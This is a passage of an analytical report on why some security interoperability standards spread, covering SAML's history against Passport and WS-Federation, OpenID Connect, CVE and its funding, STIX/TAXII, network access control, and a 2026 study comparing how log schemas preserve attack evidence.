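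Members of the Liberty Alliance disagreed about where they could compete with Microsoft's Passport. Jonathan Schwartz, an executive at Sun, conceded that Liberty couldn't beat Passport on Windows and hoped it could compete on smartphones instead. eWeek's *Liberty Alliance Waves White Flag at Passport* reports that executives at Novell and Netegrity saw more value in connecting large organisations that used different kinds of systems. Netegrity's chief technology officer said Microsoft had "nothing" to offer there.

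Passport declined before any rival standard had many users. Directions on Microsoft's *Passport Role Scaled Back* (2004) found no significant development of the service since late 2001. The job site Monster.com dropped it in October 2004. In December, eBay announced it would do the same, and Microsoft said it would stop trying to persuade other websites to use Passport.

### SAML 1.0 and Shibboleth

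The committee that wrote SAML first met in January 2001, eight months before Sun announced Liberty. Bob Morgan of the University of Washington, who took part in the work, briefly described its origins in *A Brief Survey of Some Related Work*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting in March 2006. He wrote that several vendors had similar but incompatible single sign-on products, and their customers demanded that the products work with one another and with those of other organisations. Vendors had already drafted two formats, S2ML and AuthXML, and the committee's charter required it to consider both.

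The committee hoped to submit a specification to OASIS's members by 1 September 2001. On 6 November 2002, OASIS announced that its members had approved SAML 1.0, according to Help Net Security's *Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) Ratified as OASIS Open Standard* (2002). That was 14 months after the planned submission but less than two years after the first meeting, whereas MITRE's log project, CEE, took nearly five years to publish the first overview of its architecture.

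SAML 1.0 was also much smaller in scope than CEE. It covered basic web logins and left features such as session management for later. It only had to carry a few facts about a user and specify how to deliver them, whereas a log schema has to describe whatever any product might record. The vendors also had no large base of federated customers to convert, although they had sold single sign-on inside companies for years.

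Universities needed federation for purposes such as journal access. A publisher that lets all of a university's students read a journal needs to know that a reader is a student there, but doesn't need to know which one. Internet2, a networking consortium of US universities, began the Shibboleth project in 2000 to handle such cases. Internet2 (2003) announced version 1.0 on 1 July 2003 as open-source software that more than 20 companies and universities had developed and tested. Federal grants and Internet2's membership fees helped pay for Shibboleth and related software, according to InCommon's *About Our Software*.

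Shibboleth gave SAML a free implementation with a large group of users, which CEE lacked until its final year. A university could install Shibboleth without first persuading a vendor to support SAML, and publishers that wanted to sell to many universities had a reason to accept the format. US universities formed their own federation, InCommon, in 2004.

### WS-Federation and the merger into SAML 2.0

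Microsoft, IBM, BEA Systems, RSA Security and VeriSign published a competing specification, WS-Federation, in July 2003. It was part of a family of web services specifications that Microsoft and IBM had planned in a joint paper the year before. The five companies wrote it privately and did not take it to a standards body until 2007.

WS-Federation and SAML handled browser logins in almost the same way. Morgan called this part of WS-Federation a "clone" of SAML's, and WS-Federation products could put a SAML assertion inside their messages. But the messages around the assertion differed, so a Microsoft identity provider could issue an assertion that a SAML product could read and still fail to deliver it.

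Several vendors worked with both SAML and WS-Federation. OASIS's announcements of SAML 1.1 and 2.0 name BEA, IBM, RSA and VeriSign among the participants in one version or both. These four companies wrote WS-Federation with Microsoft, which is not on either list. In May 2004 six companies showed that their products could work with Microsoft's through WS-Federation. At least three of them (RSA, Ping Identity and Netegrity) also supported SAML, according to announcements collected by Cover Pages (2004). Two protocols were few enough that a smaller vendor could support both instead of guessing which would win.

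SAML already had more customers than WS-Federation. Dan Blum of the analyst firm Burton Group counted about 200 organisations using federated browser logins in 2004, mostly with SAML. The number comes from a press release by RSA, which sold SAML products but also sold WS-Federation support. At the end of the year, another analyst described industry support for WS-Federation as "lackluster" (Kobielus, 2004, *fyi eBay Dumps Passport, Microsoft Calls It Quits*).

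Meanwhile, SAML was at risk of splitting into several versions. The Liberty Alliance had built its Identity Federation Framework on SAML and added features that companies wanted. *SAML 2.0 Provides Hope for Federated ID* (Chen, 2005) lists account linking, better ways to establish trust between organisations, and a single logout for all services. Shibboleth had its own additions. Two products could both use SAML assertions and still not work together if one followed Liberty and the other Shibboleth.

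Account linking shows what Liberty's work added. In OASIS's example, John has accounts with an airline, a car-rental company and a hotel-booking site. He agrees to link them, and the airline, acting as identity provider, identifies him to the car-rental company as "azqu3H7" and to the hotel site as "f78q9C0". Each company connects its code to its own account for John. The rental company and the hotel site can't use these codes to match their records about him, but the airline can still see where he logs in, as Microsoft could with Passport.

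Liberty contributed its framework to the OASIS committee, which combined it with SAML 1.1 and parts of Shibboleth to make SAML 2.0. The merger was easier than it would have been for unrelated formats because Liberty had followed SAML as it developed. According to Oracle's documentation, version 1.1 of Liberty's framework used SAML 1.0 and version 1.2 used SAML 1.1. The groups also shared people. Internet2 (2015) reports that Scott Cantor of Ohio State University, one of Shibboleth's main developers, and Morgan both played major roles in SAML 2.0.

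OASIS announced the approval of SAML 2.0 on 14 March 2005. In the announcement, committee co-chair Rob Philpott of RSA called the standard "the convergence point for the major identity federation initiatives deployed in the industry today" (OASIS, 2005), although it left out WS-Federation.

### The government's test lab

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, ran a programme called E-Authentication to let people use one login for many government websites. It chose SAML as the protocol, but SAML had so many options that two products could both follow it and still fail to exchange a login. Dave Temoshok, then GSA's director of identity policy, said the industry had no testing programme when GSA needed one, so GSA set up its own.

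GSA's engineers first wrote an interface specification that used only part of SAML. To join the approved list, a product had to follow this specification and then exchange logins with every product already listed. E-Authentication (2005), the lab's description of its methods, records the results in a grid, with identity providers along one side and relying parties along the other. Seven products that can play both roles make 7 × 6 = 42 combinations. An eighth adds 14 more, because it has to work with each of the seven in both roles.

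GSA's testing was thorough but expensive, and in 2007 the agency handed it to the Liberty Alliance. The alliance had tested products since 2003 at five-day events where each product needed to work with only two others. In 2007 it began to require every product to work with every other product in the round, partly because GSA asked for it (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft, Others Earn Single Sign-On Cert*, 2009). That September GSA adopted SAML 2.0 and told vendors to pass Liberty's SAML 2.0 tests before applying for its own approved list (GSA, 2007). Private customers could also use the results of the stricter tests.

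In Route Fifty's *GSA signs on with SAML* (2007), Temoshok said the lab "got standard interpretations for the standard in place". He was describing his own programme, but Gartner also concluded that the government's choice put considerable weight behind SAML. E-Authentication was still small, with 65 applications in its federation, so GSA probably influenced vendors more through expected sales than past ones.

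### Why Microsoft changed its mind

The U.S. E-Authentication Identity Federation's *Approved Product List* of 30 July 2008 listed six products for SAML 2.0, from Computer Associates, Ping Identity, Entrust, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun. It included no Microsoft product for either version of SAML, so an agency that wanted to connect a Windows system to E-Authentication would have had to buy a competitor's software.

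Three months later Microsoft announced that its next federation server, code-named Geneva, would support SAML 2.0. Cover Pages' *Microsoft 'Geneva' Framework Supports SAML 2.0, WS-Federation, and WS-Trust* (2008) reproduces posts in which two Microsoft employees explained why. Don Schmidt wrote that Microsoft had added SAML 2.0 "in direct response to customer requests" for products that worked across platforms. Mike Jones listed the three profiles that Microsoft would implement, including GSA's, and wrote that customers had called them important.

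In 2009 Microsoft took part in Liberty's SAML 2.0 tests for the first time and passed. *Liberty Alliance SAML 2.0 Interoperability Testing Results*, Jones's own report on Musings on Digital Identity, explains that Microsoft chose the test modes its customers had asked for, including one for governments. Network World wrote that the result ended Microsoft's "standoff" against SAML 2.0, and Microsoft's *Federated Identity* page repeated this. The standoff had lasted four and a half years, since the approval of SAML 2.0.

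The timing and Microsoft's own statements are fairly good evidence that a purchasing requirement affected what Microsoft, a reluctant leader, built. Its staff mentioned the government's profile, and the announcement came 13 months after GSA adopted SAML 2.0. But they also referred to customers in general, and competing products that already supported SAML would have put pressure on Microsoft even without GSA. Governments also didn't all want the same thing. Schmidt wrote that Geneva had to keep WS-Federation as well, because government agencies and military organisations were already using it.

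Supporting SAML 2.0 was also less of a burden for Microsoft than portable records would be for a leading SIEM vendor. Microsoft's software could already create SAML assertions, and the company did not have to withdraw WS-Federation. Many companies kept their staff accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory. SAML let staff use those accounts to sign in to more outside services, which made Active Directory more useful without making it easier to replace.

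### OpenID Connect, a simpler alternative

SAML suited companies with long-term partners better than people who built small websites. In slides from 2006, Morgan asked why developers kept inventing other ways to log in. Morgan's possible answers included that the documents were too long, the protocol was too complicated, identity providers were too hard to set up, and SAML wasn't available to users of PHP, the language of many small sites.

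OpenID, which bloggers began using in 2005, let people use a web address as their identity. A blog could look up the address, find the visitor's identity provider and send the visitor there to log in, without any earlier agreement between the two sites. Sites using SAML usually exchanged keys and addresses beforehand, which would have been impractical for a blog whose readers might come from thousands of identity providers. But many people didn't think of themselves as having a web address, and typing one into a login box confused them.

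OAuth solved a different problem, which was how to give one service limited access to a user's account on another. If a printing company needs Maria's photos from an online album, she could give it her password, but then it could also read or delete everything else in her account. With OAuth, the album site asks Maria for permission and gives the printing company a token, a string of characters that gives access only to the photos. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, and software companies now use it to give AI agents limited access to their users' accounts.

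An OAuth token shows that somebody gave permission, but it doesn't prove who is logging in. Suppose a quiz app gets a token for Maria's photos, and an online shop treats any working photo token as proof of identity. The quiz app's owner can give the token to the shop and log in to Maria's account there. OpenID Connect therefore adds an ID token, which names the service it is meant for, as a SAML assertion does.

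| Fact | SAML assertion | OpenID Connect ID token |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the user | Issuer | iss |
| Who the user is | NameID | sub |
| Which service may accept it | Audience | aud |
| When it expires | NotOnOrAfter | exp |
| Which request it answers | InResponseTo | nonce |

An ID token carries nearly the same information as a SAML assertion but is easier to write and check. It uses JSON, which web developers already used for most other things. SAML uses XML, which allows the same document to be written in several ways, so software must convert an assertion into a standard form before checking its signature. An ID token doesn't need this conversion because its signature covers an exact string of characters. A service that fetches the token directly from the identity provider over an encrypted connection may skip the signature check, because the connection already shows where the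 token came from.

Jones, who had announced Microsoft's support for SAML, also helped write OpenID Connect. In *Ten Years of OpenID Connect* (2024), he recalls that the group started extending the older OpenID in 2010 but changed course because developers were choosing JSON over XML. Between 2011 and 2013, the group ran five rounds of tests to see how well different implementations worked together, and it revised the specification after each round. When someone proposed a feature, the group asked whether Nov Matake, a developer who was implementing the drafts, would want it and could build it in a few hours. The OpenID Foundation approved the final version in February 2014.

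*OpenID's Second Act* (OpenID Foundation, 2011) records that staff from Microsoft and Google, which compete in many markets, helped write OpenID Connect. The specification became common in consumer websites and mobile apps, where SAML had few users to convert, while many companies kept SAML for workplace software. SAML's installed base didn't stop a better-suited specification from spreading, but the industry had to maintain both, and identity providers such as Okta and Microsoft support both.

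### What the standards left unsolved

SAML 2.0's flexibility made it acceptable to groups with different needs but also created work for them. A relying party can send its request in three ways and receive the response in two, which gives six combinations before the partners choose how to identify the user. SAML had at least as many options as CEE, but it succeeded because governments and industry groups published narrower profiles and tested products against them.

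Interoperability tests don't necessarily find security flaws. A SAML signature identifies the part of the message it covers. In a signature wrapping attack, Maria moves her genuine assertion to a part of the message that the travel service ignores and puts a forged one, naming the finance director, in its place. The software that checks signatures finds and approves the genuine assertion, but another part of the program then reads the forged one. In 2012 Juraj Somorovsky and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 SAML implementations they examined were vulnerable to such attacks. The vulnerable ones included Shibboleth and IBM's XS40 gateway. GSA's lab had approved a version of the XS40 for SAML 1.0. The lab had to make sure that valid logins succeeded, which doesn't show whether a product also accepts invalid ones.

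Single logout, which is meant to end all of a user's sessions at once, has also worked poorly. The identity provider must reach every service where Maria has a session, and each service must end its own session. If one of six services doesn't respond, she may think she has logged out everywhere when she hasn't. The US government's draft SAML 2.0 profile of February 2010 did not recommend single logout, even though vendors had demonstrated it at an OASIS event that GSA co-sponsored (OASIS, 2005).

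A login standard doesn't manage user accounts. A travel service can create an account when it receives Maria's first assertion, but it isn't notified when she leaves the firm. She can no longer log in through her employer, yet her account, her stored data and any access token she created may remain. In 2015, the IETF published SCIM 2.0, a standard for creating, changing and deleting accounts. Many services that support SAML or OpenID Connect don't support SCIM, or support only part of it, so administrators still delete some accounts by hand.

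Vendors can also charge for compatibility. Many online services include single sign-on only in their most expensive plans, and critics keep a public list of them called the SSO Wall of Shame. If a basic plan costs $10 per person each month and the cheapest plan with SAML costs $25, a company with 40 employees would pay an extra $7,200 a year for SAML. The vendor has already built the feature, but restricting it to expensive plans lets the vendor charge more to large customers, which insist on single sign-on and can afford the higher price.

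In October 2024 the OpenID Foundation started a working group called Interoperability Profiling for Secure Identity in the Enterprise (IPSIE) to deal with some of these gaps. Biometric Update's *Okta, OpenID form working group to explore new identity security standard* names Okta, Ping Identity, Microsoft, SGNL and Beyond Identity as participants. The group is writing profiles of existing specifications, as GSA did with SAML. Its scope includes OpenID Connect for logins, SCIM for accounts, and Shared Signals, which lets one service alert another, for example, that a user's session should end.

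Progress on IPSIE has been slow. *IPSIE SL1 OpenID Connect Profile* (Parecki, 2025), the first draft profile for logins, dates from April 2025 and expired on 31 October. In June 2026 the page for its latest version still showed the April 2025 text. The draft may not have been abandoned, since expired drafts can be renewed, but vendors did not yet have a finished profile to implement. IPSIE also has no equivalent of GSA's approved list, which gave vendors a reason to finish and pass tests.

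### Was it the open process or Microsoft's rivals?

Microsoft's competitors helped SAML. Sun organised the Liberty Alliance to counter Microsoft's Passport, and the alliance supplied much of what SAML 2.0 added to earlier versions. Sun, Novell and Netegrity behaved as the theory predicts challengers will. On this account, SAML succeeded because many companies feared the same rival, so a market without such a rival might not produce a similar standard.

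That account is incomplete because the SAML committee and Shibboleth both started before Liberty, in response to customers and universities whose systems didn't work together. SAML didn't cause Passport's decline, since Microsoft had largely stopped developing Passport a year before OASIS approved SAML 1.0, and eBay left Passport for its own login service.

OpenID Connect, which Microsoft and Google helped write from the beginning, is a useful comparison because it spread without an alliance against a dominant firm. A federation standard can therefore succeed without one. SAML and OpenID Connect both served products that were of little use without a partner in another organisation, and this shared need fits the earlier prediction better than the politics of either specification do. The main evidence against that prediction is that Microsoft long refused to support SAML 2.0, though vendors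 that supported both protocols reduced the harm to customers.

An open process can't be the whole explanation, because WS-Federation eventually had one too. OASIS took it up in 2007 and approved it in 2009. By 2007 many customers had already made their choice, and universities, companies and governments had been using SAML for several years. Some of them had helped write it. The two specifications did nearly the same job for browser logins, but SAML went through an open committee before most customers had chosen a protocol.

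## Three comparison cases: vulnerability identifiers, threat intelligence and network access control

SAML succeeded and CEE failed, but they differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered. SAML had a narrower scope, its users needed partners in other organisations, and the US government tested products against it. Three shorter histories help separate these explanations. MITRE's list of software flaws spread even though vendors had already built their own databases. The shared format for threat intelligence had government funding and users who needed partners, yet most users adopted only a small part of it. In network access control, the main vendors helped write a common standard, but Microsoft still dropped its product.

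### One number for each flaw

A vulnerability scanner looks for known security flaws in computers. In the late 1990s each scanner vendor gave the flaws its own names, so a customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. MITRE had this problem with the tools on its own network. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes a flaw that let intruders reach shared files by guessing an identifier. One vendor's database listed it as "nfs-guess" and another's scanner as "NFS file handle guessing check", while the public warning was titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". MITRE's staff had to match these entries by reading their descriptions.

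Martin, Christey and Baker, in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, found 12 organisations using 12 different names for the same flaw in phf, a web phone book. Matching 12 databases directly with one another takes 66 tables (12 × 11 / 2), while matching each of them to a common list takes 12.

Other researchers were trying to classify flaws by their causes, but Mann and Christey thought a plain list should come first. They pointed out that chemists had a list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table. They wanted the new list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), to link existing databases "and nothing more".

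Each CVE entry, such as CVE-1999-0067 for the phf flaw, had only a number, a short description and references. Users soon asked MITRE to add risk levels, affected operating systems and fixes. MITRE declined, partly because of the work involved and partly because it would have competed with companies that sold this information.

MITRE also did much of the work of matching other databases to CVE. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave it copies of their databases, with about 8,400 entries in total. As MITRE's staff processed such contributions, they sent each contributor a table linking its entries to CVE numbers and a list of new entries that its database lacked. Vendors could keep their own names and records, as they later did with ATT&CK labels, because a compatible product only had to let customers use CVE numbers as well. A vendor could therefore adopt CVE before its rivals did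 and lose very little.

MITRE published the first 321 CVE entries in September 1999, eight months after Mann and Christey presented their proposal. By January 2000, vendors and other organisations had 19 seats on its editorial board, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). Vendors had declared 15 products compatible or becoming compatible by October 1999, and 81 by May 2002, but MITRE had not tested these declarations. Shostack + Friends' *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006) reports over 230 products and services in the compatibility programme.

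NIST did not advise federal agencies to prefer CVE-compatible products until 2002. By then, CVE was already widely accepted, according to Mell and Grance's *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme*. Government advice may have helped later, but it can't explain CVE's early growth.

A small specification could still fail. Around 2002 MITRE began drafting the Common Intrusion Event List, which Martin and colleagues described as "a CVE for intrusion detection". It was meant to name events such as an intruder testing which of a computer's ports are open, but it never caught on. Martin and colleagues had expected trouble because intrusion detectors differed more than scanners in what they counted as one event. If an intruder tests 1,000 ports, one product may report a single scan and another 1,000 connections.

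MITRE needed rules even for counting flaws. It decided that two flaws of the same type in the same version of a program should share a number, while flaws of different types should get separate ones. It revised such rules for a year and a half before they became stable.

### Scores and automated checks

A CVE number doesn't show how serious a flaw is. In 2005 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, published the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and passed it to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. CVSS converts answers to a few questions into a severity score from 0 to 10.

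Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet without an account, special conditions or help from a user, and can then read, change and delete everything the vulnerable program controls. CVSS version 3.1 calculates the score in two parts:

- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The four factors stand for the route of attack, its complexity, the access rights it needs and whether a user has to help.
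- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87. Each 0.44 stands for a serious loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability.

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needs access to the computer itself, the first 0.85 becomes 0.55 and the score falls to 8.4. The score is the same for a hospital's records system and an empty test server, so customers still have to judge how serious the flaw is for them.

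FIRST has since published three major new versions of CVSS, most recently in 2023. None of them required MITRE to renumber a flaw, because the scores are separate from the list.

MITRE also developed the Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language (OVAL). In Route Fifty's *Look it up* (2003), MITRE's Robert Martin presented OVAL as the next step after CVE. An OVAL test might check for a certain flaw by checking whether a computer runs a version of a program older than 6.2. Any scanner that supports OVAL can run that test. NIST combined OVAL, CVE, CVSS and other specifications into the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP). In 2008 the White House budget office told federal agencies to check their Windows settings with SCAP-validated tools.

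Scanner vendors added SCAP because they wanted government sales, but it replaced few of their own tests. Tenable's scanner Nessus, for example, can run SCAP checks but finds most flaws with Tenable's own tests. A CVE number helps a customer compare two scanners, while a portable test would let the customer reuse one scanner's tests in another. Vendors therefore had less reason to support portable tests beyond what the government required.

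### Who pays for CVE

The US government has always been CVE's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. On 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum of MITRE warned the CVE Board that MITRE's contract might expire, a board member recounted in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract that night, Nextgov reported in *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension was for only 11 months.

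Some board members had already announced a CVE Foundation to take over the programme, and Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, launched a decentralised numbering system. Nobody had taken over CEE when it lost its sponsor, but CVE had far more users, and within about a day several groups were willing to keep a numbering system running. The original sponsor paid in the end, so it is unknown whether a successor could have done the job.

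CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. According to unnamed sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget and no longer competes with other projects for leftover money. The CVE Board's 24 members mainly advise, and MITRE makes the final decisions. In January, a board member again asked to see the contract, and MITRE's staff again said they could not provide it, according to the board's minutes (CVE Board, 2026).

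An amendment in Congress would have written CVE into law and capped its board at 15 members, with permanent seats for CISA and NIST, but it did not reach a vote in the House, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA wants to keep the programme and argues that private organisations would have conflicts of interest. Some Europeans object to depending on one US contract. According to CSO Online, there has been talk of changing EU law to refer to identifiers managed by the EU's own cybersecurity agency. If separate authorities gave the same flaw unrelated numbers, customers would again need tables to translate between them.

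The programme also has far more flaws to list. CVE numbers originally had room for 9,999 flaws a year, and MITRE allowed longer numbers from 2014. By mid-September 2026 the year's total had passed 67,000, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December, with AI speeding up discovery. CISA published a plan to improve the records in September. Tom Alrich, who leads a group developing product identifiers, said the plan ignored the most important problem (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, so a scanner can't automatically match the flaw to what a customer has installed. MITRE's short record made CVE easy to adopt, but it left others to do much of the work of matching flaws to products.

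### STIX and TAXII

Companies share threat intelligence, such as the internet addresses that malware contacts, because an attacker who targets one bank may try another next. MITRE developed Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a language for describing threats, under a US government contract (MITRE, 2014). A companion protocol, TAXII, carries the descriptions between organisations. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsored both.

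Suppose a bank finds malware that contacts the address 203.0.113.7. A shortened warning in the current version of STIX could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Address contacted by banking malware",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The bank puts the warning on a TAXII server, and a second bank's software collects it and sets the firewall to block the address. The finance industry was an early user. Soltra, a company owned by two financial industry bodies, built its sharing product around STIX and TAXII. In July 2015 DHS moved the specifications to OASIS. The new committee included Cisco, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to OASIS (2015).

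The committee soon decided to redesign both. OASIS's *The Transition to STIX/TAXII 2* describes the first version as hard to implement, partly because it used XML. Almost every field was optional and there were several ways to describe the same thing, so two sharing groups could both follow STIX and still produce records that each other's software couldn't read properly. As with SAML, the groups had to write their own profiles.

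STIX 1 also stored the link between two things inside the description of one of them. If one company described a piece of malware and another described a criminal group, a third company couldn't record that the group used the malware, because only the author of a description could change it. STIX 2 makes each link a separate record that anyone can create. It also uses JSON, requires more fields and drops many that people rarely used. TAXII 1 could run over several transport protocols, but as far as the committee knew, people used it only over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. TAXII 2 requires HTTPS, the encrypted version.

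OASIS approved STIX 2.1 as a standard in June 2021, almost six years after taking over the work (OASIS, 2021). Companies that had adopted STIX 1 had to update their software and convert their data, and the available converter handled old records only on a best-effort basis.

Users still fill in little of the format. In *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024), Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects from ten public sources, covering 2014 to 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule for detecting an attack. Groups that share privately may provide more detail, but the study supports the committee's decision to cut the format down.

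The incentives help explain the result. A bank can block an address without knowing who used it. But an analyst who describes the attacker's methods and motives may spend hours on work that mostly helps other companies, and adopting a richer format doesn't cover the cost of that time.

STIX also coexists with other ways of sharing threat intelligence. CIRCL, the Luxembourg centre, maintains MISP, an open-source sharing platform that has its own format but can also import and export STIX. Companies can therefore exchange data in STIX without storing it in that format, much as identity vendors supported both SAML and WS-Federation. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* lists a CIRCL employee as one of the committee's two chairs.

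### Network access control

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through many company networks, sometimes after an employee brought in an infected laptop. Network access control products check a device before letting it join the network, typically in four steps:

1. An employee connects a laptop, and the network switch holds back access.
2. A program on the laptop asks the antivirus software and the operating system whether they are up to date.
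3. The program sends the answers to a policy server.
4. The server compares them with the company's rules and tells the switch to admit the laptop, refuse it or put it on a separate network where it can download updates.

The laptop's operating system, antivirus software, switch and policy server could come from four different companies. Each of the main contenders started from the part it controlled. Cisco, the largest maker of switches, announced its Network Admission Control programme in November 2003 with three antivirus companies. Microsoft, which supplied the operating system on most laptops, announced Network Access Protection (NAP) in July 2004. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, published the first specifications for an open architecture, Trusted Network Connect, in May 2005. Cisco's rival Juniper was one of the main supporters of Trusted Network Connect,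 as the theory of challengers would predict.

Antivirus vendors would have preferred a single system, because otherwise each of their products needed three plug-ins.

The three sides did move closer. Cisco and Microsoft presented a joint design in September 2006. In May 2007 Microsoft gave the TCG its format for reporting a laptop's condition, the Statement of Health, and the TCG published it as its own specification. The IETF had also started a working group, with chairs from Cisco and Juniper. In March 2010 the IETF published two standards for the messages between laptop and server, written by people from Cisco, Intel, Juniper, Microsoft and Symantec.

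This was more agreement than CEE ever achieved, but it came more than six years after Cisco's announcement. In October 2013 Microsoft released Windows Server 2012 R2 and marked NAP for removal. Seven months later, the IETF published its standard for carrying the reports during a network login. Windows 10, released in 2015, did not include NAP.

The standard couldn't fix several problems with the product. An infected laptop could falsely report that it was healthy, and a mistaken check could stop an employee from working. Printers and many employees' own phones couldn't run the checking program. More staff used cloud services from home, where their connections never passed through a company switch. The available evidence doesn't show which of these problems mattered most to Microsoft.

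Microsoft still checks devices. Its cloud login service can refuse a laptop that its device management service has marked as unsafe. Microsoft supplies both services, so it doesn't need the IETF's message formats to connect them.

Cisco, Forescout and others still sell network access control as a product category. Many of their products use 802.1X, an older standard that lets a switch withhold access until a device logs in. Laptop and switch makers both need that standard because their products have to work together when someone plugs a laptop into the network. The IETF's standard for reporting a device's health never became a similar requirement, and vendors mostly use their own checks.

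### Testing the explanations

| | CVE | STIX and TAXII | Network access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of specification | Three fields per flaw | A large language and a transport protocol, reduced in version 2 | Several message protocols and plug-in interfaces |
| Sponsor | US government, through MITRE | US government, then OASIS | Cisco, Microsoft and the TCG, then the IETF |
| Early implementers | Scanner vendors | Finance industry sharing groups, then security vendors | Juniper, Microsoft and antivirus vendors |
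| Who benefited | Customers with several tools, and vendors that wanted their products compared | Organisations facing the same attackers | Customers with mixed equipment, and Cisco's rivals |
| Outcome | Near-universal use | A common exchange format, used mainly for simple indicators | Published standards with few lasting users |

CVE is an exception to the idea that a specification must arrive before vendors have products to protect. Scanner vendors already had large databases in 1999, but CVE let them keep these and add a number to each entry. Timing matters more for a specification such as a log schema, which requires vendors or customers to convert what they already have.

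The US government paid for CVE, STIX and CEE, and the three had different outcomes, so government funding alone doesn't explain success. A government purchasing rule got SCAP into scanners, but vendors kept their own tests. A buyer's demand can therefore lead vendors to support a specification without making it central to their products.

The theory also needs to be more specific about what counts as needing a partner. STIX users need other organisations, but they can send a list of addresses in a spreadsheet if the format is too much trouble. A SAML login, by contrast, fails when a required field is missing. Network access control needed several kinds of product to work together, but they all belonged to one customer, who could buy most of them from one supplier. Of the fields covered so far, only identity federation regularly connected organisations that had already bought different products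 and couldn't do the job without a common format.

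## What experiments, product tests and buyer surveys show

The case histories show which formats vendors adopted but can't show how much customers gain from them. A shared schema is supposed to help analysts find attacks in records from many products, and researchers have recently begun to measure whether it does.

### Fifty attacks in three schemas

In *Beyond Collection*, Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) attacked 50 vulnerable programs in containers, which are isolated environments that a script can create and delete. Forty of the programs were web services, and the other ten included databases and file-sharing software. In every attack, the attacker got in through an exposed service, ran commands on the machine, and then made it connect back to the attacker's computer. The researchers kept the raw network captures and system logs, and translated the activity into Splunk's Common Information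 Model, OCSF and the Elastic Common Schema (ECS).

They used two measures. The first, the effectiveness score, counts signatures, meaning traces that could help an analyst notice the attack:

effectiveness = signatures in the normalised logs / signatures in the raw records × 100

Many of these signatures, such as an unusually long web header, are weak evidence. The second, stricter measure is the percentage of attacks for which the normalised logs contain strong evidence of all three stages.

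The researchers illustrate both with Shellshock, a flaw in the Unix command program Bash. The attacker sends a web request with commands hidden in the User-Agent header, which normally names the visitor's browser. The server runs the commands, which write a program with a random five-letter name to the /tmp folder and start it, and the program connects to the attacker on port 4444. The raw records contained 12 signatures of these stages.

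| Stage | Raw records | Splunk | OCSF | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running commands | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Connecting back | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 9 (75%) | 8 (67%) | 8 (67%) |

Splunk's schema preserved one more signature than the others but did no better on the second measure. All three sets of logs showed the malicious header, the new program and the outgoing connection, so an analyst could have followed the whole attack in any of them.

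The results for all 50 attacks followed the same pattern.

| | Splunk | OCSF | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 743 signatures | 63% | 58% | 57% |
| Signatures of getting in | 67% | 60% | 60% |
| Signatures of running commands | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| Signatures of connecting back | 50% | 45% | 43% |
| Attacks with strong evidence of all three stages | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Most of the failures came from the first stage, when the attacker got in. In every schema, only 26% of attacks left strong evidence of this stage, compared with 90% for connecting back and 76% for running commands.

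Most of the web attacks sent their commands in the body of a POST request, the part that carries the contents of a submitted form. None of the three schemas requires a product to log the body, which may contain passwords or private messages. Only 5 of the 32 web attacks that used POST requests alone left strong evidence of entry, compared with all eight that used GET requests, with or without POST. The ten attacks on other services left no strong evidence, because normalised network logs record who connected to whom but not what they sent.

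The 27 POST attacks that Holeman and colleagues call "completely undetectable" were undetectable only at the entry stage. In their own figures, 36 of the 40 web attacks left strong evidence of connecting back, so at least 23 of the 27 POST attacks must have done so. An analyst could have found most of these intruders but might not have known which flaw to fix.

### How far to trust the schema scores

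The study counted only the fields that each schema requires, and Splunk's schema requires more of them for web traffic than OCSF does. Its 63% score therefore doesn't show that it can describe more than OCSF. A vendor that also filled in OCSF's optional fields could match that score, while a real product that left required fields empty would score lower.

All three translations came from one framework, Security Exploit Telemetry Collection (SETC), which the same researchers built. Because each schema had only one translator, the results don't show whether a weakness lies in OCSF or in SETC's translation into OCSF. The gap between Splunk and OCSF is also only 34 signatures out of 743. The signatures aren't independent, because a single attack produces many of them and most of the attacks connected back in the same way on the same port. A different set of 50 attacks could change the order.

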